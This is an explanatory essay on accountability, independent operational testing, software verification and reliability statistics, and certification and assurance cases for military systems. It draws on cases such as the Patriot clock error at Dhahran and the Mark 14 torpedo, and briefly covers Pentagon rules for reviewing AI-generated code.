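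Officers change posts every few years, which weakens any system that holds named individuals accountable. The ministry therefore requires incoming duty holders to review every existing risk to life and satisfy themselves personally that it is acceptable. They cannot plead that a predecessor signed for it. But they may lack the means to reduce a risk they find unacceptable. Under the rules, operating duty holders should have all the means they need, but no air vice-marshal can produce the trained engineers that the F-35 fleet is short of. The remaining option is to ground the aircraft, which is drastic enough to tempt an officer to judge the risk tolerable instead. Only a court can decide definitively whether that judgement was sound, and only after an accident or incident.

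### Why testers should not answer to the builders

Duty holders and commanders depend on evidence that other people produce, and the people who build or buy a weapon have reasons to want good results. A programme manager under pressure to meet a delivery date gains nothing from a harsh test. Calm weather, a veteran crew and an easy target may be enough to get a pass without falsifying anything. Independent testers don't have to meet that date, so their results are more likely to reflect how the weapon performs.

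Congress acted on this reasoning in 1983, when it created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Operational testing means trying a weapon in the field, under realistic combat conditions, to find out whether typical military users can fight with it. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) traces the office's creation to scandals over poor testing, including M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, that failed its tests. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Director comes from civilian life, is independent of every official responsible for acquisition, and may speak directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The President can dismiss the Director but must tell both houses of Congress why.

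Major programmes may not go beyond low-rate production until they have completed initial operational testing, under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*. Contractors' employees who worked on a system may not run these tests, and, as PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces* summarises the law, computer simulations alone do not count. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must make sure that whoever decides whether to buy the weapon has seen any poor test results, but does not make that decision.

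In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Director's office. The order reduced its civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It also left 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), and ended the contractor support the office relied on for analysis.

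Hegseth gave his reasons in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), writing that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of the best weapons to troops. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Albon (2025) reports in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* that, according to unnamed sources, the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence project, had also partly triggered the order.

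Some duplication is plausible, because the military services run their own operational tests. But Warren and her fellow Democrats complain that by May 2026 the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff who assess individual programmes told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. For about two months they also had trouble accessing test data, which a contractor held. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the department had cancelled or merged some of them.

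The most serious warning is that troops may receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The lawmakers' letter presents this as GAO's own finding, but GAO's summary attributes it to the office's staff. The staff are well placed to know, but they also have an interest in a larger office, and they describe a risk without naming a weapon that has failed. Another concern is the "middle tier", a fast route for developing and fielding weapons. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such projects, and that its staff feared the services might use the route to avoid legally required tests.

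Congress has since reversed part of the cut. Amendments of December 2025, recorded in the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, require the Secretary to request a budget large enough for the Director's duties. They also protect seven testing programmes, including one that assesses cyber security, until the end of September 2027, unless the Secretary sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days. By January 2026 the office had 45 authorised civilian posts. Teams had recovered unevenly, with the space and strategic warfare team growing from 3 posts to 9 and the land warfare team from 4 to 5. Carroll Quade, the acting head, wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office had continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluations. In June 2026 the office was still analysing whether its staff matched its workload.

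By the end of July the Pentagon had removed its unclassified annual weapons testing reports from public view, and readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble the reports into profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is reasonable for future reports but weaker for old ones, which anyone could have copied over the years. Warren and her colleagues want the reports restored, and argue that Congress always intended them to be public.

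The Director remains independent in law, and Congress still receives the reports, but the office is less able to investigate. GAO noted that the senior civilian deputies, whose posts Hegseth abolished, had put the office on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programmes. A small staff without that standing may have to accept whatever data the programmes choose to send, in which case its independence does much less to protect the soldier who receives the weapon.

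### Two helicopters over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were supporting an American-led operation to protect the Kurds. The weather was clear, and an American radar aircraft was overhead with a crew assigned to direct air traffic.

Air Force investigators found errors at several levels. The fighter pilots made a brief visual pass and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind gunships. Electronic checks had failed to identify the helicopters as friendly, partly because their crews were using the identification code for flights outside the zone. The radar aircraft's crew had been in contact with the helicopters but did not warn the fighter pilots. An underlying problem was that the task force had never properly integrated the Army's helicopters into its air operations.

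The Air Force charged one of the fighter pilots and several officers from the radar aircraft, but only Captain Jim Wang, who had supervised the air controllers, went to trial. A court-martial acquitted him of dereliction of duty in June 1995. The Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, then reviewed how the service had treated everyone involved. As Swain and Pierce recount, he found performance evaluations that did not reflect how serious the incident was. He added supplementary evaluations and barred the responsible officers from flying for at least three years. He told the whole service in a video that its standards required far more than compliance with the law. The courts had found nobody criminally liable, and without this second review, several officers' careers would have suffered only slightly.

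Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied organisations, offered a different explanation in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). He called it practical drift, the slow separation of what people do from what written procedures require. Planners had written rules for the worst case, in which everyone's actions must fit together. On ordinary days the units seldom depended on one another, so each adapted the rules to its own work. For example, the task force's orders required fighters to search the zone before anyone else entered, but the helicopters often went in first. Their crews also kept the same identification code throughout, and the radar controllers got used to paying the helicopters little attention. These habits caused no disaster for about three years, which made them look safe. Each group still assumed that the others were following the written rules, and those assumptions all failed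 at once when the units had to work together.

Snook's account explains why accountability did so little to prevent the disaster. Everyone involved could expect to answer for one, but hardly anyone thought they were risking it. The account is less convincing as an excuse for the pilots. Drift had removed the safeguards that should have stopped them earlier, but they still fired after a short look at aircraft they had misidentified. The theory is also harder to apply before an accident than after one, because every large organisation departs from its manuals, mostly without harm and sometimes for the better, and Snook gives inspectors little help in telling which departures are dangerous.

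### Many hands

Political theorists call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to a harm that each has a fair excuse. In the Black Hawk case, the fighter pilots could have said that nobody had told them about the helicopters, the controllers that nobody had made them responsible for the helicopters, and the helicopter crews that nobody had given them the right code.

Under American command doctrine, a superior keeps full responsibility for whatever subordinates do. By that standard, the officers in charge of the task force were accountable for the gaps between its units, but the only person to face a court was a captain. Such a doctrine can justify trust only if people expect the consequences to reach the level where the gaps arise.

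Many people can share accountability without weakening it. If a mechanic, a supervisor and a pilot each check the same bolt, the pilot has better grounds for confidence than after a single check, provided none of them skips it assuming the others will catch any fault. The danger is greater when each person answers for a separate part and no one answers for how the parts fit together. British operating duty holders must consider combined risk as well as individual risks, and at least once a year they chair a group that scrutinises the safety case across equipment, training and the other components of capability. This is a sensible way to look for drift before it causes deaths. But each duty holder is accountable only for their own area, and a mismatch between two services' aircraft could fall outside both areas.

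Accountability shared among many people can therefore still justify reliance if, wherever two organisations depend on each other, someone can see what both are doing and has the authority to stop the work. The passengers on the Black Hawks had reason to trust their own crews, but much less reason to expect that those crews and the fighter pilots were working to the same rules, because no one had made sure of it.

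## Verification and validation, and how much a run of tests can show

The people who answer for a military system depend on evidence from verification, which checks the system against its specification, and validation, which checks it against its users' needs. Both can go wrong, and even when they don't, a run of successful tests supports only a limited claim about how often the system will fail.

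### From a requirement to a tested line of code

Verification begins with requirements that testers can check. Testers can use an altimeter to check that "the autopilot shall stay within 50 feet of the selected altitude in level flight," but if the requirement were "the autopilot shall hold altitude well," two of them could watch the same flight and disagree. Engineers break such testable requirements into smaller ones for each part of the system, until a programmer can turn each into code.

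The best-known standard for this work is DO-178C, which aviation bodies in the United States and Europe completed in 2011 and civil regulators use to approve aircraft software. It requires engineers to document links, called traces, between each requirement, the code that implements it, the tests that check it and their results. A reviewer can follow the traces from the requirements to find any that nobody has implemented or tested, or from the code to find lines that serve no requirement, such as a forgotten debugging command that switches the autopilot off. Testers who worked only from the requirements would probably miss that command.

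Engineers review the code itself against the requirements and look for mistakes. They analyze properties that are hard to observe in a test, such as the longest time a routine could take or whether a counter could exceed the largest value it can store. Testers also run the finished program with normal inputs and with abnormal ones, such as an altitude reading that suddenly drops to zero. A supplement to the standard lets engineers use mathematical proof alongside testing.

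All this is expensive, so DO-178C scales the effort to the harm a failure could do. It sets objectives, which are things the developers must show, and for some of them it requires a checker who did not write the item:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew barely able to cope | 69 | 18 |
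| C | Much smaller safety margin or much heavier workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Inconvenience, such as a changed flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more of its objectives need an independent checker. The tests also become more thorough from level C to level A. Level C tests must run every statement in the program, and level B tests must also take every branch. Level A tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

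Engineers choose the level from a safety assessment, so if they wrongly judge a failure to be minor, the software that could cause it gets too little checking. A team that meets all 71 objectives still has no figure for how often its software will fail.

### Validation with ordinary crews

Whoever writes the requirements may misunderstand what users need, and armed forces look for such mistakes mainly in operational tests. The Pentagon's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) distinguishes these tests from developmental ones. Developmental testers use instruments and controlled conditions to check that a product meets its contract and to find out why it fails. Operational testers judge whether the product is effective, suitable and survivable in realistic missions. Both groups may take data from the same event, but they evaluate the data separately.

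Suppose an army is buying a radio. Developmental testers might put it in a heated chamber and measure the signal. Operational testers would give it to an infantry platoon with ordinary training for a week in the field, while an opposing force tried to jam it. They would set a criterion beforehand, such as the share of messages that must arrive within a minute. Ordinary soldiers should use the radio in this test because the maker's engineers know which menu to avoid and never have to carry it up a hill at night. The army's own mechanics should also do the repairs, because the maker's staff won't be there to do them in wartime.

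Realistic conditions make each trial slow and expensive, and its results harder to interpret. If a message fails to arrive, the cause may be the radio, jamming, a hill or a tired operator. The operational testers may need the developmental testers' instruments to tell which.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery protecting the air base there never engaged the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the arithmetic in the battery's computer.

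After the Patriot's radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where it will be next and processes only the signals from that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the target's speed and on the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer converted the count to seconds with only 24 binary digits of precision. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so each tick introduced an error of about a ten-millionth of a second. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times, and the errors added up:

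| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target fell outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100.

The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and they expected crews to move it every few hours to avoid detection. The flaw was nearly harmless in those conditions. In the Gulf, crews kept their batteries in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at five times the speed of sound. The Patriot could therefore have passed every check against its original requirements, and a thousand short exercises, without anyone noticing the flaw. Those results would not have validated it for the Gulf, because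 validation applies to a particular use.

The Army nearly fixed the problem in time. American commanders had decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot project office learned from their data that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials assumed that other crews did not run the system for that long, but they still corrected the software and released a new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

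Officials could have worked out how long the system could run by simple proportion. It loses its target when the gate has shifted by 50 percent, and a shift of 20 percent in eight hours means 50 percent in about 20 hours. Restarting the computer reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. In wartime there is little chance to repeat a full validation, and the project office was already adapting the software to a new kind of target, but stating a limit on running time would have taken almost no effort. A limit might not have saved the barracks, since even a working Patriot can miss, but it would have given the battery a chance to fire. The Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 had different causes, involving both the crews and the software.

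### The Mark 14 torpedo

American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14, a torpedo that ran too deep, sometimes exploded early and often failed to explode when it hit. According to the Naval Submarine League, the Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, was both responsible for testing the torpedo and had ostensibly certified it for combat.

*Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, explains how the depth error survived years of checks. Newport measured depth with a recorder inside the torpedo that, like the depth control, worked by water pressure. Engineers had placed both devices where the pressure differed from the pressure at the torpedo's true depth, so both were wrong in the same way and their readings matched. Testers sometimes checked the depth directly by firing torpedoes through nets, but the nets drifted in the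 current, so when the holes and the recorder showed different depths, the testers trusted the recorder. Test torpedoes also carried buoyant practice heads so that the Navy could recover them, and these heads became less realistic as the bureau raised the explosive charge from 507 to 668 pounds.

In fleet exercises, crews set their torpedoes to pass under the target ship so that neither would be damaged, and nobody checked how far under they went. In 1938 a destroyer command off California found that half its torpedoes had malfunctioned. Many had hit the bottom, 90 feet down, and surfaced with mud on their heads. The bureau's investigator gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance. In the summer of 1942, submariners finally showed with their own net tests that the Mark 14 ran about 10 feet too deep. By then, Pacific Fleet submarines had fired over 800 torpedoes with little success (Cox,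 2017, *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*).

The torpedo also had a secret magnetic exploder, meant to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel, where there is no armour. The official history records a single destructive test, in May 1926, when the first shot sank an old submarine. An enthusiasts' site, WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*, counts two shots, one of which failed. Either way, the bureau never repeated the test before the war. It ran most of its other tests at one magnetic latitude, although the Earth's magnetic field varies from place to place. Submariners estimated that about 10 percent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the bureau put the figure at no more than 2 percent.

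In mid-1943 the Pacific Fleet ordered its submarines to disable the magnetic feature, which exposed another fault in the exploder's contact mechanism. A square hit could jam the firing pin. That July the submarine Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at one tanker and claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes produced explosions. Submariners confirmed the fault by firing torpedoes into a cliff. Until they had a better exploder, they aimed to hit at an angle because, as Cox notes, square hits were the most likely to fail.

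Service records were also unreliable, so they did not reveal the fault sooner. A report from mid-1943 listed nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. The official history concedes that such reports were inaccurate. A captain looking through a periscope at night could easily mistake a dud for a miss, or an early explosion for a hit.

Cox writes that before the war the Navy never tested a production torpedo against an actual target. Part of the reason was cost, since a torpedo cost about $160,000 in today's terms. Admiral Blandy, the head of the bureau, eventually ordered that the Navy adopt no torpedo device as standard until testing it in conditions as close as possible to battle.

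The Patriot's checks may have been adequate for the use its designers intended. The Mark 14's depth checks were unsound from the start, and another thousand runs with the same recorder would have produced the same wrong depth.

### How many successes are enough

Even testers with sound instruments must decide how many trials to run. ASTM (2021), a standards organisation, defines reliability as the probability that something will work for a specified time or amount of use under specified conditions. *Reliability Test Planning*, guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, gives two typical requirements. A fuse must ignite more than 90 percent of the time, and a howitzer must have a 75 percent chance of completing an 18-hour mission without failure.

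If each fuse works with probability R, the chance that n fuses all work is Rⁿ. With a true reliability of only 90 percent, 16 fuses would all work about 18.5 percent of the time. A run of 16 successes is therefore fairly good evidence that the reliability is higher than 90 percent. Statisticians say it demonstrates 90 percent reliability at 80 percent confidence, because fuses with a reliability of 90 percent or less would pass the test less than 20 percent of the time.

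In general, testers who see no failures need enough trials to make Rⁿ no larger than 1 − C, where C is the confidence. Taking logarithms gives the number of trials:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

If the testers allow one failure, they need more trials for the same claim:

| Reliability to show | Confidence | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 16 | 29 |
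| 99% | 95% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Demonstrating a failure rate one-tenth as high, at the same confidence, requires about ten times as many trials. The Mark 14's exploder had only one or two trials, depending on the source. One success in one trial shows only that reliability is at least 20 percent, at 80 percent confidence. If the enthusiasts' site is right and one shot of two failed, that figure falls to about 11 percent.

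The probability that the fuse meets its requirement also depends on what people knew before the test, so 80 percent confidence does not mean an 80 percent chance that it does. Nor does the confidence level limit the manufacturer's risk of having a good fuse rejected. A fuse that works 95 percent of the time is better than required, but it would get through 16 trials without a failure only 44 percent of the time. Allowing one failure in 29 trials raises its chance of passing to 57 percent but requires 13 more fuses.

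For equipment that runs continuously, testers count hours. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the chance of lasting t hours is e^(−t/θ), where θ is the mean time between failures. The howitzer's 75 percent chance of lasting 18 hours corresponds to a mean of about 62.5 hours. The STAT T&E COE (2013), a US military centre for test design, describes a shortcut called the three times rule. To show a mean of 100 hours at 80 percent confidence, testers run a drone for 300 hours and accept at most one failure. The centre's imaginary drone programme also has a higher objective of 200 hours, and a drone that exactly met it would still fail this test about 44 percent of the time.

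### What the formula assumes

All these numbers depend on assumptions that testers can easily break. One is that the trials are independent, meaning that a failure in one does not make a failure in another more likely. Sixteen fuses may all work because they came from one good batch, which is little evidence that the next batch will work. Running a program 299 times on identical input usually counts as only one trial, because the program produces the same output each time.

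The system must also stay the same during testing. If engineers fix a fault after the 200th trial, the earlier successes came from a slightly different system. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix could do. In their view, the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

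Tests must sample the conditions of use in roughly the proportions in which they occur. 299 successful Patriot runs of four hours each would total nearly 1,200 hours without a failure, but would provide no evidence about the twentieth hour of a single run. This requirement is especially hard to meet in war, because the enemy chooses some of the conditions. Tests of learning systems fail to meet it in further ways.

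Finally, testers must recognise a failure when it happens. Newport's could not, which is why their long record of good depth readings was worthless.

### Failure rates too low to test

It is practical to run a few hundred trials of a fuse, but software that can crash an airliner is usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. They add that military systems often have lower safety requirements than comparable civil ones, because protection from the enemy requires sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative designs needed to protect against faults.

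In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such software would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years for the first failure, and they would need several failures to draw a sound conclusion.

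Reaching the target can take impractically long even if engineers predict reliability from how quickly it improves as they remove bugs. In one experimental program, removing six bugs reduced the chance of failure on each input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

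Common faults show up early in testing, and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a command and control system in which nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another hope is redundancy, where several teams write separate versions of a program and the computer uses the majority's answer. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together in only about one hour in 10 billion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than there would be if failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every programmer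 to handle correctly.

Further experiments cannot show that the versions fail independently at the level of reliability aircraft need. Suppose the versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often as independence implies. Butler and Finelli observe that testers could watch for 100 years and probably see no shared failure. The testers might then wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

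Slow systems are an exception. If software receives one input a day in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's test takes 1.3 years on average, or 16 days if the software receives one input a month. Such a test might be practical for a simple alarm, but flight control software handles ten or more inputs every second.

### What other evidence adds

Testers usually know something about the software before they test it, such as the design team's record, proofs about parts of the code, or years of service data from an older version. Littlewood and Strigini work out how much this knowledge helps by using Bayesian statistics, in which people start with a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives.

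They calculate that, for someone with no prior knowledge of the software, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving the next 10 is 99 percent, but the chance of surviving another 1,000 is only 50 percent. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of testing without failure. Someone who starts with more confidence in the software needs less testing, but that confidence needs its own support. Anyone who claims an even chance of surviving a million hours after a thousand-hour test must essentially have believed the claim before the test.

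A good record provides some support, but not enough. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92 percent. Even this figure assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini say nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

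A proof can cover every possible input, where tests cover only a sample, but it applies to a description of the program and its surroundings. A correct proof that the Patriot's clock error stayed tolerable for runs of under eight hours would not have helped at Dhahran, where the system had been running for longer.

Simulation has done the most to extend how long software can be tested. On 10,000 computers, each running 100 times faster than real time, a billion simulated hours take about six weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. But they say that doubt then moves to the test harness, which feeds the software its inputs, and to the oracle, which judges whether each output is right. The Mark 14's depth recorder was in effect a faulty oracle, and faster testing would not have corrected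 its errors.

Doubts of this kind can outweigh the test result. Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that a safety system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If nobody knows how the system would perform if the expert is wrong, the cautious assumption is that it would always fail. Its chance of failing on the next demand could then be just over 1 percent, about a hundred times the expert's figure. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that engineers should treat such confidence formally, because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge and because expert judgement will remain important.

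Engineers disagree about what to do when they cannot demonstrate the required reliability. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, set no numerical targets for software errors and relied on good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that it required a very low failure rate but accepted evidence that could not show one. IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, it also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate through such testing.

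Ashmore, who worked at Britain's defence science laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require such measurement, and a team that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. This seems right, and Littlewood and Strigini also deny that one numerical limit applies to all software.

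When tests can't demonstrate the required reliability, designers can sometimes avoid needing it. Guidance for Britain's nuclear industry in the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged designers to use separate backup systems. A simple backup is also easier to test, but it helps less in an aircraft whose main system cannot safely be switched off in flight.

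### Code written by AI

The Pentagon's 2026 software instruction, in force since 8 September, applies these practices to AI-generated code. It treats such code as "unverified input" and holds developers fully accountable for it. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security. AI-generated code, including automated tests, must go through the same or similar review and security testing as handwritten code. Teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that officials nonetheless regard AI-assisted development as a "significant force multiplier".

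This is a sensible starting point, because fluent code is not necessarily correct. How well this approach works depends on the reviewers. GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports that teams at a US Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it reaches production. The reviewers are clearly selective, but we can't tell from this figure how many faults remain in the code they accept.

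It is important to include the automated tests, because if one model misreads a requirement and then writes both the code and its tests, the tests will pass, much as the Mark 14 torpedo's depth recorder agreed with its depth control. DO-178C calls for independent checkers, which suggests having a person or a different model write the tests. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason to prefer a person who goes back to the requirement, since different models may fail on the same difficult cases.

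The Department of War also wants teams to deliver software continuously, which makes it harder to build up evidence about any one version. To compensate, it asks for automated testing and monitoring throughout a program's life. If a team replaces its software every week, no single machine runs a version for more than 168 hours. Even if a version runs for that week without failure, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it only an even chance of running for a second week without failure, unless there is other evidence about it.

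## Certification of equipment and the assurance case

A certificate records an authority's decision that the evidence about a system is good enough. It covers only a particular version of the equipment and stated uses, so changing even a few lines of software creates a version that the certificate does not cover.

That authority should have no strong incentive to sign too easily. This is hard to ensure in military aviation, where one ministry may own the aircraft, create the risk and regulate it. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, Britain keeps its regulator organisationally separate within the ministry so that the people who prepare a safety argument do not also accept it.

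### From a design to a single aircraft

Airworthiness is an aircraft's fitness to fly without significant hazard to crew, passengers, ground staff or the public below. Certifying it takes several steps, beginning with the design.

A type certificate covers an aircraft's drawings and specifications, so it can apply to an aircraft that nobody has built yet. It does not show whether the factory built a particular aircraft to that design, for example by fitting the right bolts.

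Each aircraft therefore needs its own check. Under European civil rules, which European military rules follow closely, the authority issues a certificate of airworthiness once it has evidence that the aircraft conforms to the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. These are separate requirements, since an aircraft with the wrong bolts may fly safely for years without conforming, and one built exactly as designed may have corroded since it left the factory.

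Continuing airworthiness is the work that keeps an aircraft in the condition for which it was certified. Approved organisations and qualified staff must do the maintenance on schedule. When service experience reveals a dangerous fault in a type, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive ordering owners to inspect or repair their aircraft. A civil certificate remains valid until the authority withdraws it, provided the owner keeps up the required maintenance, so a missed inspection can invalidate it.

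Modifications need approval too, as with the F-35's new processors. Even a repair needs an approved design, because a patch riveted over a crack can move the stress elsewhere. Approval is harder for military fleets because two aircraft of one type may carry different weapons or sensors, and equipment for night flying or air-to-air refuelling may require extra crew training. The Military Aviation Authority therefore wants a safety case to begin by defining exactly what "the aircraft" includes.

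A certificate can also stop applying because people start using the equipment differently, as Patriot crews did in the Gulf. Nobody revokes the certificate when this happens, so the problem is easy to miss.

What counts as airworthy also depends on who could get hurt. If an uncrewed aircraft crashes, the danger is to people on the ground. A NATO standard therefore doesn't treat a controlled descent into a chosen empty area as a catastrophic failure, even if it destroys the aircraft.

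### Fixed rules and assurance cases

Until 1974, British law on workplace safety consisted largely of separate rules for each industry. Officials wrote these rules after accidents, prescribing particular remedies for known dangers. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 set general goals and left organisations to work out how to meet them. Many organisations began to write safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, to show that they had met these goals. In 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry led to regulations that required safety cases offshore. Cullen described a safety case as a way for an operator to demonstrate to itself, as well as to a regulator, that its activities were safe.

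Fixed rules are easy to check. If a rule requires a fire detector in every engine bay, an inspector can check it in a minute, and two inspectors will agree. But rules cover only the dangers that somebody foresaw. An assurance case can deal with a new machine or an unusual mission, because the people who write it must ask what could go wrong with that machine on that mission. However, they also choose the argument, and a skilled writer can make a weak one look convincing.

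In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate safety argument. The Military Aviation Authority says this works because commercial flying happens in a stable and well-understood setting. Military flying varies much more, so the authority wants a single safety case covering the aircraft, the people and the surroundings. The operating duty holder owns this case once the aircraft is in service. Certificates of compliance with fixed rules form part of the evidence for it.

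### A small case worked through

Imagine an air force that wants to use a helicopter to carry up to ten passengers between prepared landing sites in daylight. The top claim is that this helicopter, at a named modification standard, is acceptably safe for that job. The Military Aviation Authority suggests dividing such a claim in two:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
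| The helicopter is safe to operate | Type certificate for this modification standard; maintenance records; reports of faults in service | The design is safe within set limits, mechanics keep each helicopter to that design, and parts fail no more often than the designers assumed |
| Its crews operate it safely | Flying orders; training records and logbooks; records of supervisors' monthly logbook checks; surveys of the landing sites | The orders keep flights within the limits, pilots have the training and recent practice to follow them, and the sites are suitable |

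The argument joining the two sub-claims is that, enemy action aside, an accident on one of these flights would have to come from the helicopter itself, which the first sub-claim covers, or from how and where people fly it, which the second covers. The sub-claims fit together because the limits in the flying orders are the ones for which the designers and testers have evidence. If the orders allowed twelve passengers but the tests covered only ten, both rows could look sound and the top claim would still fail.

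The assurance case also assumes that the people who wrote it have thought of every credible hazard, which no certificate can establish. The best support for this assumption is a systematic search for hazards that includes the people who fly and repair the helicopter, and a continuing review of incidents.

Evidence includes activities as well as documents. A logbook is good evidence of recent practice only if somebody keeps it accurate, which is why the table includes the supervisors' checks. If those checks stop, the logbooks look the same but support the claim less well. Pilots also need enough working aircraft to practise in, so a shortage of spare parts can weaken the second sub-claim even if nobody breaks a rule.

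Suppose a commander wants to fly the same passengers at night. The engine evidence still applies, but the crews may need night-vision training, the cockpit lighting may dazzle them, and somebody must survey the landing sites again. The structure of the assurance case makes it easier to find what has to change.

Authors should work down from the claim to the evidence it needs. If each department begins with the documents it already has, they will probably produce the best argument those documents allow. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose work the British manual draws on heavily, calls the result an "apologetic" safety case, in which the authors explain why it is all right that the system doesn't quite work as intended.

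### Tate's proposal: claims for named people

A duty holder, a passenger and a commander might mean different things when they ask whether they can trust a helicopter. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, would replace the word "trust" with more exact claims. He calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and avoids undesirable actions when employed correctly, and that the people who work with it dependably employ it correctly. A system is assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. An assurance case should therefore state which stakeholders it addresses, what it claims and how confident they need to be in those claims.

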